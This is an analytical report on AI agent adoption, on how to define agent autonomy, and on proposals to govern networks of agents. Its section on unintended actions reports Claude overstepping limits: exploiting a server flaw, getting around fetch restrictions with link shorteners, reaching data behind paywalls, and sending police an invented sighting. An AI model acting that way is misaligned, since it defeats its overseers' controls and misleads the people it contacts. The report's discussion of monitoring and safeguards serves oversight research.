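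The number of published tools is generally a poor guide to how much they are used. Software development and other IT work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads, while business management, finance and customer service accounted for 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. Companies' official servers provided less than 5% of the tools but accounted for 58% of downloads.

Action tools rose from 27% of usage to 65% over the 16 months. Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein measured usage by downloads, which were obtainable for only 3,854 of the servers, and counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has 15 tools for clicking and typing and five for reading, each installation adds 15 actions and five readings, even if the user's agent only reads pages. The shift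 is probably real, since developers are choosing servers that can act, but the share of tool calls that change something may not be 65%.

AI also helped to write many of the servers. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Claude Code was involved in 69% of all servers with such signs. Stein looked for labelled traces in a project's first month, such as a settings file for a coding agent or a change that credited an AI co-author. This method misses unlabelled help, but it also counts a server as AI-assisted even if the AI wrote very little of it. The trend matters for how quickly tools spread because a standard saves no work until someone has written a server.

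The study covers only public tools, so it leaves out those that companies build for themselves. It also excludes remote servers and most of the ready-made connectors in ChatGPT and Claude, so it hardly overlaps with the Agentic AI Foundation's figures. Some downloads don't represent new users, because a program that sets up a fresh virtual machine for each job may install the same server every time. Stein warns that the data may mostly show which tools developers are trying out.

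In one of the study's examples, a programmer could have connected an AI assistant to Google Calendar four to eight months before most users of Claude and ChatGPT. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub on December 5, 2024, within weeks of MCP's release. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar connection to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT in August.

### What the surveys count

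Surveys count people or firms instead of installations, but their results vary widely. The longest series, from the US Census Bureau, shows AI use rising from 3.7% of businesses in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025 (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The figure then jumped to about 18%, but only because the bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and started asking whether a business used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026).

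*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share had reached a quarter by December 2026. Comparing that with the 10% of late 2025 overstates the growth, because about eight of the 15 percentage points came from the new question.

Firms also seem to have foreseen their recent growth in AI use. TechInformed reports on a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper that compares businesses' plans with what they did six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. If standard connectors had suddenly brought in many firms with no earlier plans to use AI, the second figure would probably have been well above the first. However, these figures predate the summer's surge in ChatGPT's tool calls.

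The share of firms that use AI can be very different from the share of workers those firms employ. If nine firms have five employees each, a tenth firm has 55, and only the largest uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of workers are employed by a firm that does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment.

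Surveys of workers give even higher figures. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports results from the GenAI Adoption Tracker, which draws on a national survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The table lists these results alongside those from the other surveys.

| Source | Who answered | What counted as use | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenberg, Census data | US businesses | AI in any business function | 25 |
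| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69 |
| Nordqvist, May 2026 | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 45 |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | AI at work a few times a year or more | 53 |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | A few times a week or more | 32 |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Daily | 16 |

Gallup's three figures come from one survey, so the 53% and 16% figures differ only in how use is defined. The tracker's estimates of working time are more informative. Workers used generative AI for 6.3% of all work hours, an average of about five and a half hours of a 40-hour week per user. It saved an estimated 2.2% of all work hours, or 53 minutes a week per worker, including non-users.

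In *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, Kemp (2026) finds that frequent AI users report less searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration or mental effort. Effects on company profits have been slower to appear. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no higher than before.

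None of these figures separates a worker who asks a chatbot to reword a letter from one whose assistant reads her email and books her travel. The surveys count people without recording whether their assistants connect to other tools. The MCP data cover those connections, but not how many people use them. The number of people who regularly use a combined assistant is therefore still largely a guess.

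### Agents that employers don't know about

Surveys of businesses also depend on what managers know, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) collects evidence that employees often use AI without approval. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. People who hide their use from an employer may also hide it from a pollster, so surveys of workers could underestimate use too.

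An agent is harder for a company to notice than a chatbot in a browser, because it can be a short script running on the employee's own machine. A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 developers' environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. Some of these servers were missing from the company's central inventory. The vendor sells tools for finding such software, and developers are the group most likely to have it.

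Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers and tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine ordinary programs. They also tried a simple rule that flags any program that has an outside connection and runs commands, but it flagged harmless programs that behaved just like agents. Their detector avoided this by identifying the service at the other end of the connection. However, a single scan caught an intermittently running agent only about a third of the time, so a company that looks for agents can still undercount them. The test did not measure how common such agents are.

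The same paper models how unapproved tools could multiply. Suppose each employee uses an agent to build half a tool a month, and the company retires 15% of existing tools each month. Some of the tools are agents, and they create enough new ones to add 10% a month. The number of tools then levels off at 0.5 / (0.15 − 0.10), or ten per employee. If the company retires only 5% a month, the number grows without limit.

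Canale and Soulis chose these values to illustrate the model and do not claim that any company has reached the point of unlimited growth. They know of no measurement of how often one unapproved agent creates another without human involvement. Stein's data on AI-assisted servers show that tools have become easier to make, but people may have started all of those projects.

### Where use spreads fastest

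Software development suits combined tools unusually well. A programmer can install an MCP server without waiting for the rest of the firm to change its procedures. Automated tests catch many of an agent's mistakes, and programmers can undo most of the others because they keep old versions of their code. According to Gallup, 44% of technology employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries, the share was between 8% and 17%.

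Use spreads more slowly where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. Stein found that tools for high-stakes occupations usually help with the less risky parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is a partial exception. The number of public servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The total number of tools grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools did not spread unusually fast. A published payment server may also never be used to make a payment.

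The bookkeeper's firm could probably start using an assistant that drafts payments for her approval much sooner than one that pays invoices by itself, even if both use the same model and bank connection.

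## Pipelines, agents and the single autonomous system

The bookkeeper's two payment assistants can have the same parts, so counting the parts does not show how they differ, which is in how much they decide and do without her.

### Workflows and agents

In December 2024, Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang of Anthropic distinguished workflows, or pipelines, from agents in the guide that Willison summarised. The steps in a workflow follow "predefined code paths", while in an agent the model directs its own process. Willison praised the guide for giving a clear definition. His main complaint about the word "agent" is that most people who use it assume everyone else means the same thing by it.

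Pipelines are easier to test than agents. A pipeline with three yes-or-no branches has at most eight paths, so a tester can run them all. An agent that makes ten calls and can choose from 20 tools each time has 20^10, or about ten trillion, possible sequences, even before counting what it might send to each tool. Most would be senseless, but nobody can list the sensible ones in advance. Schluntz and Zhang recommend using the simplest design that works and, if that is an agent, testing it extensively in a sealed-off environment.

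Two of the designs classed as workflows are borderline cases. In one, a central model divides a task among helpers without a preset list of subtasks. In the other, one model reviews another's drafts in a loop, and for complicated searches the reviewing model decides whether to search again. Both presumably count as workflows because code fixes the overall pattern, but a model makes many of the important decisions.

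Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a later guide, adds that agents recover from errors and persist toward a goal. Persistence is separate from choosing one's own steps. A chess program, for example, chooses every move but has no goal to pursue after the game ends.

### Five questions about autonomy

Five questions separate the properties that the word "agent" runs together:

1. Who chooses the next step? It can be code, a person or a model, and many systems mix them.
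2. Does a goal persist between requests? An agent repairing a bug may work for hours, but it is finished when the tests pass. An instruction to keep a website running has no end.
3. Does the system have lasting memory? Any record that it writes and later reads counts, including a file of its own past output.
4. What can it change in the world without approval? Reading a calendar changes nothing, moving a meeting is easy to undo, and a bank transfer may be impossible to undo.
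5. Can its owner remove or replace a part? An owner might withdraw one tool, switch to another model or stop the whole system.

The answers to these five questions can vary independently. A thermostat has a standing goal and almost no memory. The heating assistant that stored the figure for a homeowner's annual heat demand had memory, but no goal between her visits. A single autonomous system, in the sense that worries many writers on AI safety, is at the extreme on all five questions. It chooses its own steps, keeps a goal and a memory, acts without approval, and has no part that its owner can remove and still have the rest work.

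### Four hard cases

| System | Who chooses the next step | Goal between requests | Lasting memory | Changes without approval | Removing a part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly pipeline that reads its own output | Code | In effect, yes | Yes | Whatever its last step does | Easy |
| One model in a loop with 20 tools | The model | Only if someone sets one | Only if the harness saves notes | Whatever the tools allow | Easy for a tool, harder for the model |
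| Coordinator whose helpers are copies of one model | Mostly the coordinator | Only if someone sets one | Only if the harness saves notes | Whatever the tools allow | Easy for one helper, harder for the shared model |
| Agent whose user approves every step unread | The model | Only if someone sets one | Only if the harness saves notes | Nothing on paper, everything in practice | Depends on the design |

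Suppose a bakery runs a pipeline every night. Code adds up the loaves sold that day, a model forecasts the next day's demand from the total, and an ordering program sets the number of loaves to bake. Customers want 100 loaves a day, but each forecast is 2% below the latest sales figure. On the first day the bakery makes 98 loaves and sells them all. The sales record does not include the people who left without bread, so the next forecast is 96. After 30 nights the bakery makes about 55 loaves (100 × 0.98^30).

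The model never chose a step, and each forecast was close to the figure it received. Yet the system moved steadily in one direction for a month, much as if someone had told it to shrink the business. A fixed path makes each night's run predictable, but someone also has to check how the results of one run affect later ones. Here, recording when the bread ran out would probably be enough to reveal the problem.

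A model with 20 tools has many parts, but the model alone chooses every step, as it would with only one tool. Adding tools usually increases what such a system can change in the world, so an assistant can become more autonomous as it gains parts. Having separate parts does give the owner some control, since she can remove the payment tool and keep the calendar.

When a coordinator directs several helpers, the helpers may check one another's work, but how much this reduces errors depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each checker misses 10% of errors. Three independent checkers would all miss the same error only 0.1% of the time. If the three are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, they miss 10%, no better than one checker. If half of each checker's misses are errors that no copy can detect, and the other half are random, the three together still miss about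 5%. Giving the copies different instructions or documents may help, but a model from another developer is more likely to miss different errors.

In the last case, an agent asks its user to approve 200 steps a day. Reading each request properly would take 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a day, but she spends only five minutes on them, or 1.5 seconds each. Her approval limits the agent only if she would refuse a bad request, and her employer could test this by inserting 50 requests that she should refuse. If she refuses only one, her approval stops about 2% of bad steps, and the agent is nearly as free as it would be without her.

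### Drexler's argument for services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, challenged the common assumption that a superhumanly capable AI would be a single agent with a goal of its own. K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. A service is a task that a system performs for a client, and the client can be a person or another program. His argument has roughly four premises:

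1. People value AI for the tasks it performs, such as driving a car or proving a theorem.
2. Services can be general together even if no single one is. General intelligence requires the ability to develop new abilities, and services that design, build and test AI systems could supply it jointly.
3. Developing new services does not require an agent with a lasting goal, or a system that modifies itself.
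4. A collection of bounded, competing services is not one agent with one aim.

Therefore, people could get AI that does any task they want without building one autonomous system that does them all, and they would have little practical reason to build such a system.

The second premise raises the large question of whether a network of limited systems could reach general ability. For the third, Drexler's best example is the self-driving car. The manufacturer can collect data from the whole fleet, train a new version, test it and send it out, so a car does not have to learn from its own journeys. If one car would meet a certain hazard once in 1,000 years, a fleet of 100,000 would meet it about 100 times a year. The fleet therefore improves much faster than a car that learned alone, and its software stays fixed between updates.

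One of Drexler's arguments for the fourth premise is that a rational AI need not pursue a grand objective. Some writers inferred otherwise from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a numerical score for outcomes. Drexler replies that the theorem's conditions are so weak that even a program that does nothing, or one that acts only once, satisfies them.

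There is also no standard way to add up the utility functions of several agents. If one service proposes designs and another looks for faults in them, their aims conflict, which is why the client uses both. The client can also consult one service without the other, or go to a competitor, whereas a single agent offers no such choice.

The conclusion is about what people need, and Drexler does not predict that they will build only that. He expects someone to build general autonomous agents unless others actively prevent it, and he expects advanced services to make building them easier. He also says there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

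The bakery example shows why the third and fourth premises do not guarantee control. None of the components had a lasting goal, but the combination behaved as if it had one. Drexler warns that connected services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour in this way. The fourth premise also depends on real diversity among the services, which a coordinator with five copies of one model does not provide.

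A more basic difficulty is that some tasks people want done are open-ended. A shop owner may want an AI to run the shop profitably for years. Drexler's definition of a service is broad enough to include this, and he names money-maximising systems as an especially hard problem. The useful distinction may therefore be between bounded and unbounded tasks, since an agent can perform either.

Drexler reviewed his argument in 2023, after large language models had become widespread. He had expected separate specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise and write code. He granted that general agents looked easier to build than he had thought, and that this significantly weakened his claim that building broad ability into one system would be needlessly complicated. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be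 more useful or safer than a structure of task-focused agents. Developers could give a general model a narrow role, and he thought its general ability made this easier.

Recent evidence on AI research bears on the third premise. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

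The finding fits Drexler's expectation that AI would speed up AI development inside ordinary research organisations, without one program rewriting itself. The work might still go faster with a more autonomous system.

### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

The opposing argument responds to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool and an agent both calculate which action would score best on some measure, but a tool explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route but does not drive the car.

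Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by a pseudonymous essayist, argues that this arrangement will not last. The economic half of the argument begins with what people want, which is usually a result. A traveller wants to arrive, and directions are only a substitute. A person who has to approve or carry out each step also slows the system down, and the delay matters more as the machine gets faster. If the person's share of the total time is *h*, and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

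1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

If human work takes up a fraction *h* of the original time, speeding up the machine can make the whole job at most 1/*h* times faster. Suppose an agent works for 50 minutes and its user spends 10 minutes on approvals. If the agent becomes ten times faster, the job takes 15 minutes instead of 60, and approvals take up two-thirds of that time. If the agent finished instantly, the approvals would still take 10 minutes, so the job would be only six times faster.

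The person may also stop improving the result. Gwern describes chess contests in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes decided more and more games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. When people can no longer improve on the machine, competitors who rely on the machine alone have an advantage.

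The other half of the argument, about intelligence, is that a system can learn and compute more efficiently if it chooses what to look at, how long to work on it and what to fetch next. Suppose a bug appeared in one of a program's 1,000 versions and stayed in all the later ones. Someone who must choose all the tests in advance has to test nearly every version to be sure of finding the first faulty one. A system that chooses each test after seeing the previous result can halve the range each time and needs about ten tests.

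Gwern also offers a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can match a tool where actions do not help and beat it where they do. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. Real agents often do not meet this assumption, as in the tests where a model with five added components scored lower than the same model with tools alone. The proof also leaves out the harm from a wrong action, which could outweigh a small gain in performance. Gwern accepts that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the shift to agents in some fields, but thinks there will always be pressure to make it.

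### How far the two arguments conflict

The search for the faulty version needs only a few lines of ordinary code. It chooses its own tests, so it has some agency in Gwern's sense, but it stops when it finds the bug and keeps no goal afterwards. Drexler could call it a bounded service. Gwern's points about intelligence are a good reason to let a system choose its next step, and his points about speed are a reason to let it act without approval. Neither gives much reason to let it keep a goal between requests. The demand for persistent goals comes from people who want to hand over open-ended jobs, such as the shop owner.

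Drexler also answers the argument from speed. In trading or combat, people may have to let machines make tactical decisions because humans react too slowly. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and allow more time, so people can consider an AI's advice before acting on it. A trading firm could let software place each order while its directors decide how much money to risk. His answer seems right for decisions that are easy to recognise as strategic, but it is less reassuring when a series of small choices gradually commits the firm to something its directors never discussed.

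The computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different answer to Gwern when GPT-3.5 was a current model. He thought that tools and agents would specialise more than compete, though he did not deny that agents would be useful or argue that people must always stay in the loop. On his account, most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict a fixed body of data, which involves no action in the world. He estimated that this stage used 99.9% of GPT-3.5's training computation, and that a light additional layer made it a chatbot. If so, an agent is mostly a non-agent with a small addition, and Gwern's claim that agents learn better applies only to the addition.

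Developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Barak's percentage is therefore out of date for newer models. However, developers can still use a model trained with extensive reinforcement learning as one step in a fixed pipeline, because the training method does not determine how the model is used.

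Gwern's forecast has been largely right about products. The growing use of action tools in Stein's data suggests that assistants increasingly act as well as advise. But most of these assistants still work on finite tasks, which is closer to what Drexler described.

### How long a task agents can finish

The case for removing people from the loop is stronger if an agent can finish a long job without help. METR measures this with the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests models on the same tasks. A model may finish a task much sooner than a person would.

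A simple version of the calculation gives the probability *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A model with a long horizon can still fail often. With a horizon of 27 hours and a *β* of 1, for example, it would complete 90% of three-hour tasks, half of 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 81-hour tasks.

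The best models had a horizon of about one hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 27 hours could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The analysis could not test whether METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which might also affect the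 doubling time.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Increasing the time horizon tenfold is therefore much easier from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

The horizons also give some evidence on Barak's answer. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that they were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and linked the faster growth to the rising share of computation used for reinforcement learning. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share was already large. Tenfold a year equals a doubling every 3.6 months, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

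An earlier look at the same measure was less favourable to reinforcement learning. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) reports having thought that scaling up reinforcement learning might bring horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Horizons grew somewhat faster that year than before, doubling about every 135 days instead of every 185, but there was no very large jump. Learning from action seems to have added a good deal to what prediction alone provided, though the horizons don't show how much each contributed.

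Models do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may be temporary. For now, it is a reason to keep people involved in choosing what to work on, even if they no longer supervise each step.

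Knowing an agent's time horizon is not enough to answer any of the five questions. An agent with a long horizon may have no memory, no standing goal and no permission to change anything. But longer horizons tend to reduce supervision. In a 40-hour project, someone has 40 natural occasions to look at the work if each assignment takes one hour, but only four if each takes ten.

### Unintended actions on real websites

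The fourth question, about what a system can change without approval, is harder to answer than a list of its permissions suggests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. It worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

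Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal impact, and considers them much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. Outsiders have limited ability to check this claim, because the company is assessing its own product and left out details to protect the organisations involved. Still, the report goes against the company's interest, which makes the basic facts more credible.

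The link-shortening cases are the most instructive for classifying assistants. Someone reading the fetch tool's settings would have concluded that certain addresses were out of reach, but the model could reach addresses the settings were meant to block. Website forms raise a similar problem. A developer may give an agent a browser so that it can read, but the agent can often use the same browser to send a message to the police through a form. The reliable way to answer the fourth question is to test what the whole system can do, including when the permitted route to its goal is blocked.

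None of the four behaviours requires a goal that outlasts the request. Anthropic's September assessment examined more serious cases, in which Claude had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given, except in some cases where they tried to end the task. Each incident involved a single instance of Claude, which did not try to coordinate with other agents or hide what it had done. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions.

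This partly supports Drexler, since the models did not pursue goals beyond the task. But it also shows that limiting an agent's task does not necessarily limit the methods it uses. An agent that will stop once it finishes an exercise can still do damage before then, particularly if it treats a restriction as an obstacle to get around.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the October findings. Anthropic could do this without retraining Claude because web access was a separate part of the system. A customer could remove web access just as easily, but an assistant that books restaurants or searches for current prices could not do its job without it.

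## Whether general ability could arise from many limited systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. Most AI safety methods assume that a developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider whether general ability might instead first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general on its own. They call this "patchwork AGI" and name Drexler's services model as a forerunner.

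Some researchers compare a network of limited AI systems to a research institute, which can solve problems that none of its staff could solve alone. They are most concerned about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it, since a developer who set out to build one could add safeguards along the way.

### The argument for a patchwork

The argument has roughly four premises:

1. AI agents have uneven skills, and different agents have different gaps, partly because each has its own tools and harness.
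2. For most tasks a cheap specialist is good enough, so buyers will keep many kinds of agent in use.
3. Standards such as MCP and A2A let agents find one another and exchange work.
4. A coordinator can give each part of a task to an agent that does it well, and a better coordinator could raise the whole network's ability at once.

Therefore, a network could cover the full range of human tasks before any single agent does.

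Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with a financial report. Agent A receives the request and delegates the search for market news and company filings to agent B. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary. Together, the four agents can do financial analysis that none of them can do alone.

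The example explains the division of labour but is weak evidence for the conclusion. One model in a loop could have the search service, the document parser and the code tool, just as the heating assistant had its three tools. Agent A can't do the analysis alone mainly because nobody gave it the tools to do it.

The fourth premise is easier to defend. Suppose a job has ten steps, and the network has an agent for each step that succeeds 95% of the time. If the coordinator picks the right agent 80% of the time, and the wrong agent always fails, the network finishes about 6% of jobs. Replacing the coordinator with one that picks correctly 98% of the time would raise this to 49%, with no change to the agents.

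How soon this could happen depends partly on adoption. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but if standards bring the cost close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues think it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) are more confident. In *Position*, they call systems of coordinated agents a foreseeable route to AGI, partly because no single model leads on every benchmark. But models that lead on different benchmarks may still fail at many of the same tasks. Where their strengths differ, a router that sends each task to the best model would provide much of the benefit without agents having to cooperate.

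### How to recognise one

There may be no clear moment when a patchwork of limited systems becomes general, whereas a single model has a release date and a set of test scores. Tomašev and colleagues would look for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, in enough different fields to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete and how often new partnerships between agents produce new abilities. They could also look for an "intelligence core", the researchers' term for a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information.

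The condition about members working alone is too easy to meet. If one copy of a model has only a browser and another has only a calculator, the pair can do tasks that neither could do alone. A stricter test would compare the network with the best single model, given all the network's tools.

People may also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues accept that this could make the idea trivial, since a system with a person in it can already do a great deal. They would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives, coordinate the work, and hire people only for narrow jobs. For example, the agents might plan a building survey and pay someone to photograph the roof.

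Elsewhere they describe a mature agent economy in which people mainly coordinate the agents and check their work. People would then be doing much of what the weaker definition assigns to the agents, so such an economy might be very capable without being a patchwork AGI.

### Safeguards for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose governing the network much as a regulator governs a market. Their plan has four layers: market rules, standards for individual agents, monitoring, and outside regulation. They expect no single measure to be enough. Combining the layers adds much protection only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

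The market rules are the most detailed part. Agents would work in a sandbox, separate from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, with controlled channels in and out. Each agent would have a permanent identity tied to a legal owner and a reputation based on its past work. Before taking a high-stakes job, an agent would deposit a bond, which its owner would lose if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently.

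Fees would discourage agents from creating problems for others. For example, an agent that added text to a shared database would pay a high fee if 95% of the text repeated what was already there, because duplicate text makes everyone's searches slower and less accurate. Automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop activity if, say, transactions between agents suddenly multiplied.

To enter the market, an agent would have to meet minimum standards, such as resistance to malicious prompts and a reliable way to shut it down. Trained overseers with automated tools would then watch for warning signs, including an intelligence core. They would keep some of their thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise learn to stay just below them. Outside the market, governments and insurers would assign liability, set premiums according to risk, and limit how much computing power one group of agents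 could accumulate.

The plan has several difficulties, most of which its designers acknowledge. The market is useful only if it affects the outside world, but every connection to that world can also let harm out. The designers want people to check outputs before they take effect, but a large network could overwhelm these reviewers, just as the user who had 200 steps a day to approve was overwhelmed. Safety checks also make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors could undercut it unless buyers pay extra for certified agents. A powerful company, or the network itself, could also capture the central enforcement system and switch off the safeguards.

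A more immediate problem is that agents already work outside any such sandbox, so someone would have to persuade or require their owners to move them into a more restricted market.

Others have begun to develop parts of the plan. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes a "governance graph" that sets out rules for agents and applies them while the agents work. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes an agent economy that monitors individual agents and pairs of agents, but lists the lack of a way to detect an intelligence core forming across the network as a gap.

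### Whether several agents do better than one

The patchwork argument assumes that agents gain by dividing up work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work and checks it.
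- In a decentralised team, the agents debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, but its members can also message one another.

The study had grown to six benchmarks and 260 configurations by 2026, when the journal Nature Machine Intelligence published a version of it. A configuration is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools and instructions and a similar computing budget. The table shows average scores across models.

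| Benchmark | Task | Single agent (%) | Highest reported team score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | +2.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | +0.6 |
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | +28.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | −1.1 |
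| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | −22.2 |
| WorkBench | Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | +3.5 |

The wrong kind of team could do much worse than a single agent. On PlanCraft, independent teams scored 17.0%, which was 70% below the single agent's score. Averaged over all the benchmarks and all four kinds of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3% relative to a single agent.

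Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read about regulation while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator then combines their findings. This supports using a financial report as an example of useful cooperation. Making an item in Minecraft does not split up this way. A single agent looked up the recipe for a stone wall, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

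### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict a configuration's score. In their equation, the benefit of more agents is proportional to:

0.040 − 0.236*s*

Here *s* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit is zero when *s* is 0.17, or a success rate of about 45% by the paper's conversion. Adding agents should help below that rate but hurt above it, because a more capable agent leaves less room for improvement while the team still uses part of its budget to communicate.

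The 45% figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the second coefficient were exactly right, the crossing could lie anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The second coefficient is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark.

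The rule correctly predicts the direction of the difference for five of the six benchmarks in the table, all except WorkBench. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it was right for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks. But it is little help in predicting the size of the difference. On three of the benchmarks, single agents scored between 31% and 35%, and the best teams scored 3, 1 and 28 points higher. Whether a task divides naturally probably matters more than whether a single agent scores above or below 45%.

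These experiments test the patchwork hypothesis only indirectly. The hypothesis requires a network to do things that no single agent can do, but the experiments measure whether a team makes better use of a fixed budget, which averaged just 4,800 tokens per trial. In the main experiments, all the agents on a team also had the same model and tools, so there were few differences for the team to exploit.

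Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. The centralised teams scored an average of 12.6 points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while the decentralised ones scored 2.0 points higher. These results give little support to the idea that diversity improves performance, although the members of each mixed team differed in their models and not in the tools they could use.

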